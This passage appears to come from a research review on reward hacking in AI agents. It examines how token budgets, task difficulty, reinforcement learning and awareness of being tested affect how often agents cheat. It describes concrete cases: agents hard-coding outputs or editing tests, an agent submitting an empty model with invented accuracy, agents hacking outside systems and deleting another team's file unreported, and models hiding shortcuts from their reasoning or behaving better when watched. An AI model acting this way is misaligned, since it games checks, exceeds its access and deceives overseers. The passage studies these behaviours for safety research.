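Cutting the budget from 21,000 tokens to 1,000 raises the exploit rate from 0 to 50 per cent. The rate returns to zero only when the budget is too small for the agent to do anything. If the exploit took 30,000 tokens instead, a cap of 21,000 would prevent it without losing any honest solutions. The lookup-table compiler in the previous section may be closer to this case, since it appeared only late in a long search.

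The example also assumes that the agent sometimes cheats when it runs short of budget. An agent that always gives up instead has an exploit rate of zero at every budget.

### How little reasoning an exploit needs

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this difference in effort to detect hacking. The length of a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how much work an answer took, because a model can take a shortcut and still write a long, plausible derivation. So they cut the reasoning off at several points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the average proxy reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that earns 0.9 at every cut-off point scores 0.9, while one whose reward climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 scores 0.45.

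To test the method, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". Models that hacked could earn most of their reward with only a small part of their reasoning, whereas honest models needed nearly all of it.

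On one set of mathematics problems, the method detected hacks with an F1 score near 1, where 1 means no missed hacks and no false alarms. A larger model that read the full reasoning scored only about 0.7. The method can wrongly flag a model that keeps writing long after it has solved an easy problem, because that model's reward also arrives early.

A cap on reasoning tokens would do much the same as these cuts, so it would have reduced the hacking models' performance only slightly and the honest models' performance a great deal. With the "else" loophole, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so a cap could not have prevented its exploit.

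Wang and colleagues also made the planted answer harder to use by replacing a number such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. With the plain number, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Versions that needed one, two or three extra calculations took progressively longer, but every run ended near full reward, so the extra work only delayed the hacking. But three small calculations are much less work than solving a hard mathematics problem, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the two took about the same effort.

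KL divergence rose in much the same way whether a model was learning to hack or learning to solve the problems. In that setting, a KL cap tight enough to stop the hacking would also have stopped legitimate learning at about the same point.

### When honest work stalls

If agents cheat because honest work takes too much effort, they should cheat more on harder problems. *Coding or Cheating?* tested eight models on 20 tasks from three large software projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). The agents could read the code but not change it, they had no internet access, and the researcher had removed all later history from their copy of the project. Nearly every model looked for an existing answer, although these restrictions left none to find.

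The agents usually began with an honest attempt and turned to the project's history when that stalled. If the history contained no fix, some searched the underlying storage for deleted versions, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code. None of the eight models did this on two of the simplest tasks, correcting a malformed email address and adding a missing file-type label. More models tended to try it on harder tasks. The correlation is weak, though, because there were only 20 tasks, all chosen to be challenging. Difficulty was measured by how much the reward varied between attempts, so a task that every agent failed would have counted as easy.

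Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline model, showed almost no such behaviour. Yet in Jain's audit for Cursor, most of the same model's successes came from retrieving the known fix. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since *Coding or Cheating?* treats routine browsing of the full history as honest, even if it turns up later changes.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. Nine had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers. An agent could pass some of these nine problems only by copying the expected outputs into its program or by changing the tests. The table shows how often agents hard-coded answers.

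| Agent | 145 ordinary problems | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The right-hand column represents only four, three and two cases because there were so few faulty problems. The difference is still large, but it comes from problems that honest work can't pass, so it doesn't show what happens when honest work merely takes longer. The ordinary problems were hard too. Claude Code solved only 42 per cent of them correctly, and it rarely hard-coded answers to the rest. It more often wrote programs that relied on a rule of thumb, which Gabor and colleagues counted separately from hacking.

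*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from models' internal activations that failure itself leads to cheating. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of hacking. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story as a signal of a task going badly. When they told a model that its repair had failed the tests, the signal grew with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten.

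On the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, this signal rose in Qwen3.6-27B over the ten turns before the model cheated, but barely changed in runs without cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then altered the signal directly. On one task, reducing it cut the exploit rate from 97 to 39 per cent. The model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest repairs for longer. On another task, strengthening the signal raised the rate from 41 to 87 per cent. A much larger reduction eliminated cheating on the first task, but the model then often reported that failing tests had passed.

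These interventions covered only two tasks and one model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in a hack. If repeated failure does promote cheating, the effect of a limit depends on what it restricts. Stopping a run after a few failed submissions would prevent failures from building up, but giving the agent too few tokens for each attempt would cause more of them.

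Longer tasks also led to more hacking in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The exploit rate was low for tasks with one or two linked stages, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five before levelling off. The paper attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks, because agents at that length had to produce results they could no longer check themselves. Length alone may therefore matter less than whether agents can check their work.

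The altered SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench* showed the opposite pattern, with agents cheating more on tasks whose original versions were easier. *ImpossibleBench* suggests that this is because an agent also has to understand the code to cheat, which takes longer in a complicated project. This result is consistent with the argument that agents cheat when it takes less effort than solving the task honestly. The altered tasks have no honest solution, so making the underlying problem harder can only increase the effort needed to cheat. On solvable tasks, difficulty increases the effort needed for both honest work and cheating, and its effect on how often agents cheat depends on which increases faster.

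### Tests of reasoning budgets and time pressure

Few experiments have varied a budget and measured the exploit rate. The most direct is in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which tested models in eight settings where breaking the rules would earn a better score. In one, a model acting as a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and could invent a summary of the missing article that would pass an automatic check.

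For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro used their developers' own low and high effort levels. All six models had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, all six rates would be higher by chance about once in 64 times. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. In the sales task, the Claude models hacked less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more.

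On average, then, a smaller reasoning budget lowered exploit rates slightly, but the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning at all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that reasoning can have opposing effects. It gives a model that tends to exploit by reflex a chance to reconsider, but it helps a model that works out exploits deliberately to find them.

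These results don't test well whether a tight budget encourages cheating because cheating takes less work. In most of the settings, the honest response was short, such as leaving out the missing summary or reporting that the quota had not been met, so even the low budget was probably large enough for it. A proper test would use solvable tasks that also have an exploit, with a budget large enough for the exploit but too small for the solution.

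Such a test would also need to confirm that the limit restricted the model's reasoning. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with caps of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The sessions were indistinguishable because the model typically used only about 400 tokens per turn under either cap. An effort setting can change more than the length of the reasoning. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort left the number of turns almost unchanged on a customer-service benchmark but increased it on SWE-bench Verified. Any change in hacking on SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from the extra turns.

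The evidence on time limits is weaker still. *EvilGenie* gave agents ten minutes per problem and did not vary the limit. Gabor and colleagues point out that more time could raise the exploit rate, by letting agents discover that they can't solve a problem, or lower it, by letting them replace a hard-coded answer with a real solution.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) asked models whether they would take a shortcut in a set of written dilemmas that included time pressure. Answering as themselves, the models said they would take it in 1 of 700 cases. When told to take on human impulses such as stress, they said so in 64 of 700, and more often as the pressure increased.

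The models' answers to the dilemmas poorly predicted their behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 per cent of runs when Ozer and Nti gave it small coding tasks with a contradictory test. Two Claude models never cheated. The coding experiment varied pressure through repeated failure and the threat of shutdown, not through time limits, and no effect of pressure survived correction for multiple tests. Such an effect would be hard to detect in a model that never cheats or nearly always does. Adding a sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 further runs, a far larger effect than any from pressure.

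Two benchmarks of agents that write test code varied the agents' budgets, but neither measured exploit rates. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), extending the time limit from 60 to 600 seconds raised the average pass rate from 10.5 to 92.4 per cent in Java and from 5.5 to 91.4 per cent in Python, but the code still often failed to reproduce the intended behaviour. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps helped two open-weight agents submit more finished work, but the work was no more faithful to the specification. Faithfulness improved only when the limit rose from 50 to 80 steps. In both benchmarks, a very tight budget mainly led to unfinished work, which is harmless if the developer can see that it is unfinished.

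### When the limit becomes part of the score

Developers sometimes enforce a limit by penalising each use of a resource. This changes the proxy reward, so it can create a new way to hack. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions with a search engine. When only correct answers earned reward, the models soon searched on almost every question, and eventually about half of their searches came after they already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty on searches reduced these unnecessary searches but also discouraged necessary ones. Accuracy fell below the level reached without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

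Suppose, for example, that a correct answer earns 1 point and each search loses 0.2 points. The model is right 30 per cent of the time if it guesses and 60 per cent of the time if it searches twice. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while searching twice earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training therefore favours guessing, even though guessing halves the number of correct answers. A hard cap of two searches would not have this effect, because searches within the cap would carry no penalty.

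Tang and colleagues penalised searches more selectively. For each question, they compared attempts with and without search. They penalised every search if the model could answer reliably without searching, but if it needed to search, they penalised only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt. They applied these penalties only to fully correct answers, and only after the model had learned to search well. In the example, where two searches are necessary, searching would then earn the full 0.6.

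With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method reached 45.8 per cent accuracy and averaged 1.13 searches per question. Applying the penalty from the start of training reduced searches further, to 0.95, but accuracy dropped to 40.9 per cent, so judging the models only by their number of searches would have meant choosing the worse one.

Limits on reasoning can also lead to cheating. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) studies models that choose between reasoning first and answering directly, with a reward that encourages direct answers when they are good enough. Under a simpler version of the reward, the models learned to label a response as direct and then reason inside the answer. These responses became much longer during training, so the models earned the reward without using fewer tokens, which was its purpose.

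### Do stronger models cheat more?

Using a weaker model is another way to limit optimisation, but the evidence is mixed on whether it reduces hacking. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores in weaker models. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in either direction.

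AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Cheating meant acting outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was not the target. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

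These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each try to cheat on 40 per cent of impossible tasks, and the weaker model's cheats pass the tests 50 per cent of the time while the stronger model's pass 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that when they write large programs honestly, both pass 95 per cent of the visible tests, but the weaker model passes 60 per cent of the hidden ones and the stronger model 85 per cent.

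| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cheats on impossible tasks | 20% | 36% |
| Attempts to cheat | 40% | 40% |
| Visible minus hidden pass rate | 35 points | 10 points |

*ImpossibleBench* uses the measure in the top row, so it doesn't count failed attempts to cheat. In *EvilGenie*, for example, most of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions to ordinary problems failed even the visible tests. AISI counts attempts. *SpecBench* uses the measure in the bottom row, which also picks up honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that weaker models had produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose parts failed to work together, so the weaker models' larger gaps are mostly not evidence of deliberate cheating.

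Whether a stronger model cheats more also depends on the tasks. It can finish more of the solvable ones honestly, but on impossible tasks its extra ability can only make a cheat more likely to work. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less. Because they tested every model on the same problems, they could not rule out that the more capable models were instead hacking on harder problems that the benchmark didn't contain.

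AISI used a language model to find cheating in the transcripts and describes its figures as lower bounds. If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, the actual rate of attempts could be rising even if the detected rate is flat.

None of these comparisons isolates capability, because the models also differ in how they were trained. AISI suggests that training methods have a substantial influence on cheating. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt offer a cleaner comparison between networks of different sizes, which more often favoured the smaller ones, but those were simple control agents trained directly on the faulty reward. Among current language models, the gap between GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks is much larger than capability would predict. A developer who wants less cheating would do better to measure each candidate's exploit rate on similar tasks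 than to pick the weakest model that can do the job.

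## Do models given more reinforcement learning cheat more?

Comparisons between stronger and weaker models don't account for how the models gained their abilities. *We need to RL less*, an essay posted in August 2026, argues that developers apply so much reinforcement learning to programming and similar skills that models become obsessed with completing their tasks, at the expense of their other values. Such a model does whatever it expects the grader to score highly. One of the essay's examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers.

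If the hypothesis is right, a model's exploit rate should rise as it receives more reinforcement learning, even on tasks unlike those it trained on. Training on easier tasks should also lead to less hacking than training on tasks at the limit of the model's ability.

### Why hard tasks might teach cheating

The essay quotes another writer, 1a3orn, who says the best tasks for making a model smarter lie at its "edge of competence", where it probably fails on one try but succeeds within 64 tries. According to 1a3orn, repeated failure puts the model in an internal state resembling desperation, which makes it more likely to cheat, so much of its training takes place in that state. The experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues in the previous section support a link between repeated failure and cheating in one model, but they tested that model after its training was finished and did not study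 the effect of training.

Hard tasks could also teach cheating without any such state. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 1 in 100 attempts, however hard the problem, and training scales each reward as GRPO does, by how many standard deviations it is from the average for that problem.

| Honest solutions | Cheats among passing attempts | Reward for a pass, in standard deviations above average |
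|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 attempts | 39% | 6.2 |
| 1 in 4 attempts | 4% | 1.7 |

On the harder task, cheats make up ten times as large a share of the rewarded attempts, and each cheat receives almost four times as much reinforcement. This mechanism works only if the task can be exploited, whereas the essay's argument about desperation could apply even if every environment were secure.

The essay recommends tasks that a model passes in about four tries, along with better detection of hacking, less exploitable environments and tasks that honest work can solve. It treats using easier tasks as a way to "RL less", but this doesn't necessarily reduce training, because a developer may need many more of them to reach the same ability.

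One commenter conjectured, using invented numbers, that this trade is still worthwhile. If an easy task teaches a tenth as much as a hard one but causes a hundredth of the misalignment, ten times as many easy tasks would produce the same ability with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter knew of no study that could confirm or refute this. Another commenter doubted that developers would give up the drive to finish tasks, because it is so useful. For example, when Anthropic's Fable model was asked to find out how a video game mechanic worked, it searched the web without success, then downloaded 84 megabytes of decompiled source code and worked out the answer.

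### The same models before and after training

The largest reported difference comes from Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Both started from the same pretrained network of 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5).

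In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the prediction model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time constraints.

On harder versions of the tasks, V3's exploit rate was 3.9 per cent and R1-Zero's was 22.3 per cent. The gap in percentage points was wider than on the standard tasks, but R1-Zero's rate fell from about 23 times V3's to about 6 times. V3's near-zero rate on the standard tasks therefore partly reflects how easy they were.

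Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training. Unlike R1-Zero, V3 was trained on example answers, which may have discouraged cheating. The lowest reported rates also don't fit the stated sample size. That sample works out at roughly 70 scored runs per model for each family of tasks, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4 per cent, yet the paper reports 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for V3 in all four families. An error of that size would not close the gap with R1-Zero, but it makes the ratio between the two models' rates unreliable.

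Thaman's comparisons within other companies show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent, while its reasoning models ranged from 6.8 per cent for o1 to 11.8 per cent for o3. Anthropic's results are harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in 3.9 per cent of runs and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Thaman classes 3.7 as more reasoning-focused, but that doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 received less reinforcement learning.

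Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models with public weights, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent of its starting value. It rose by 56 per cent from DeepSeek V3 to R1, far less than the 23-fold difference Thaman found with another descendant of V3. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the tasks and the rest of the training.

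The smallest increase was between two OLMo models. The earlier model had already learned to imitate reasoning written by R1 and another trained reasoning model, QwQ-32B, so it may have picked up some of their behaviour. The later one had also received direct preference optimisation, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning harder to isolate.

Across the four pairs, exploit rates rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. These models had trained heavily on mathematics and code, so the pattern fits the hypothesis. However, some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models often made too little progress in the more complicated settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned to cheat from exploits that training rewarded, or whether reasoning training in general makes cheating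 more likely.

### Checkpoints from a single run

A developer can avoid many of these confounds by comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during a single training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compares checkpoints from a run that OpenAI used to develop o3's capabilities, before any safety training. It measures reward-seeking, defined as how far a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

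Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a trap. They therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty.
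2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set and compared how the copies behaved.

The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a coding task it could finish only with that tool.

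| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Percentage-point gaps can mislead when rates are near 0% or 100%, because rates can't go past those limits. Log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)) for a rate R, have no such limits, and the gap in log-odds also grew, from 0.7 to 4.2.

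The late checkpoint might just have learned the documents better. To check for a general change of this kind, Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and also tested conflicts between other authorities. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models followed the grader more often as training went on. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law changed comparatively little. The trend is therefore specific to the grader, although its strength varied between evaluations and it comes from one run at one company.

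Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur without each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of learned habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker may behave well if it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour. In the table, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

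The two tendencies seem to be related. Højmark and colleagues applied the coding-style test to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly, changed far less.

### Rates in released models

Results from released models are less consistent. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model succeeds at in half its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that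 take people between a few minutes and a day. In one, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
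| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's evaluation confirms that a leading model can cheat often, but it doesn't identify the cause. METR did not publish the cheating rate or compare versions of the model with more and less training. It also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can change the rate.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. The results are hard to reconcile with a simple relation between training and cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Some of the figures below come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,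 ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, and their models took the seven lowest places. Small differences near the top mean little, since a model that always cheated in just one of the 25 scenarios would score 4 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, must have cheated in at least 16 of them. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than beating a test. In one run, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without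 reporting it.

If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra with at least as much reinforcement learning as its predecessors, heavy training does not always lead to frequent cheating, at least in tests. But companies don't publish comparable figures for how much reinforcement learning each model received. Their models also differ in size, how easily their training tasks could be exploited, whether hacks were penalised, and later safety training.

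These differences can make more reinforcement learning appear to reduce cheating even when it increases it. Suppose doubling reinforcement learning doubles the exploit rate at two companies, from 1 to 2 per cent at a company with secure training environments and from 20 to 40 per cent at one with exploitable environments. If the first company releases its more heavily trained model and the second its less heavily trained one, the public sees a rate of 2 per cent for the model with more training and 20 per cent for the one with less.

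The hypothesis can also explain Gray Swan's ranking after the fact. The essay quotes a suggestion that the same training strains a small model more than a large one, because the large one has ability to spare. Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, so a high rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this suggestion. But in Thaman's tests Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated less than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.8 against 4.6 per cent. Unless someone measures the strain independently, the hypothesis can claim support whether the stronger or the weaker model cheats more.

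### When a model knows what the test measures

A model may also have a low exploit rate because it thinks someone is checking. In a test posted on LessWrong in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's exploit rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the tester told it that the environment measured its behaviour. The statement may have worked partly as an instruction, by making clear that the tester cared about more than the score.

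This can distort a ranking. Suppose one model cheats in 34 per cent of ordinary runs but only 7 per cent of runs it identifies as likely tests, and it identifies nine in ten evaluation runs that way. Its measured rate is then 9.7 per cent. A second model that cheats in 15 per cent of all runs would look worse, although it would cheat less than half as often as the first in ordinary use. If reinforcement learning makes models both more likely to cheat in ordinary use and better at spotting tests, measured rates could fall even as actual rates rise.

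*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models in their eight settings very rarely mentioned being tested. But they could read only part of most models' reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

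METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A future model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against what its models write in their reasoning.

In a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement. Even without such a penalty, 28 per cent of the exploits in Thaman's tests had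 no explicit justification in the reasoning.

Whether a model cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents from six leading models could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94 per cent when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These differences arose without any further training, so tests of single agents may be a poor guide to how the same models behave in teams.

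### An experiment that would separate the causes

To test whether reinforcement learning itself increases cheating, a developer would have to train copies of one starting model, varying only that training. Half the copies would train in environments with known exploits and half in the same environments with the exploits removed. Within each half, some copies would get tasks the starting model solves about once in four tries, and others would get tasks it solves about once in 64. The developer would replace tasks as the models improved, to keep these success rates roughly constant, and would save checkpoints throughout.

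| Comparison | What a higher exploit rate in the first group would show |
|---|---|
| Late and early checkpoints, exploits removed | More training increases cheating even when cheating earns nothing |
| Exploitable and secure environments, same number of steps | Rewarded cheats teach the model to cheat elsewhere |
| Hard and easy tasks, same final ability | Training at the edge of competence increases cheating |

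The last comparison has to be between models of equal ability, because a model trained on easy tasks for the same number of steps might cheat less only because it had learned less. This comparison would also test the commenter's conjecture about using many more easy tasks. Wong and colleagues varied difficulty and the reward for hacking in small training runs, but did not compare models of equal ability or measure cheating on unrelated tasks.

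The final tests should use new tasks that honest work can solve and that contain exploits the models never met in training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* offers a suitable method because software can detect its planted exploits without relying on a judge or on the model's written reasoning. Each checkpoint should attempt the tasks both with and without being told that the environment measures behaviour, and the tests should otherwise resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. Højmark and colleagues' method could then show whether a checkpoint that cheats less no longer seeks the grader's approval or has formed a different belief about what earns it.

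Each combination would need several training runs, because chance can decide whether a particular run learns to hack at all, as it did in Wong and colleagues' runs on easier problems. Even thousands of attempts by a single trained model would therefore not be enough. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates of 5 and 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 430 independent attempts per group.
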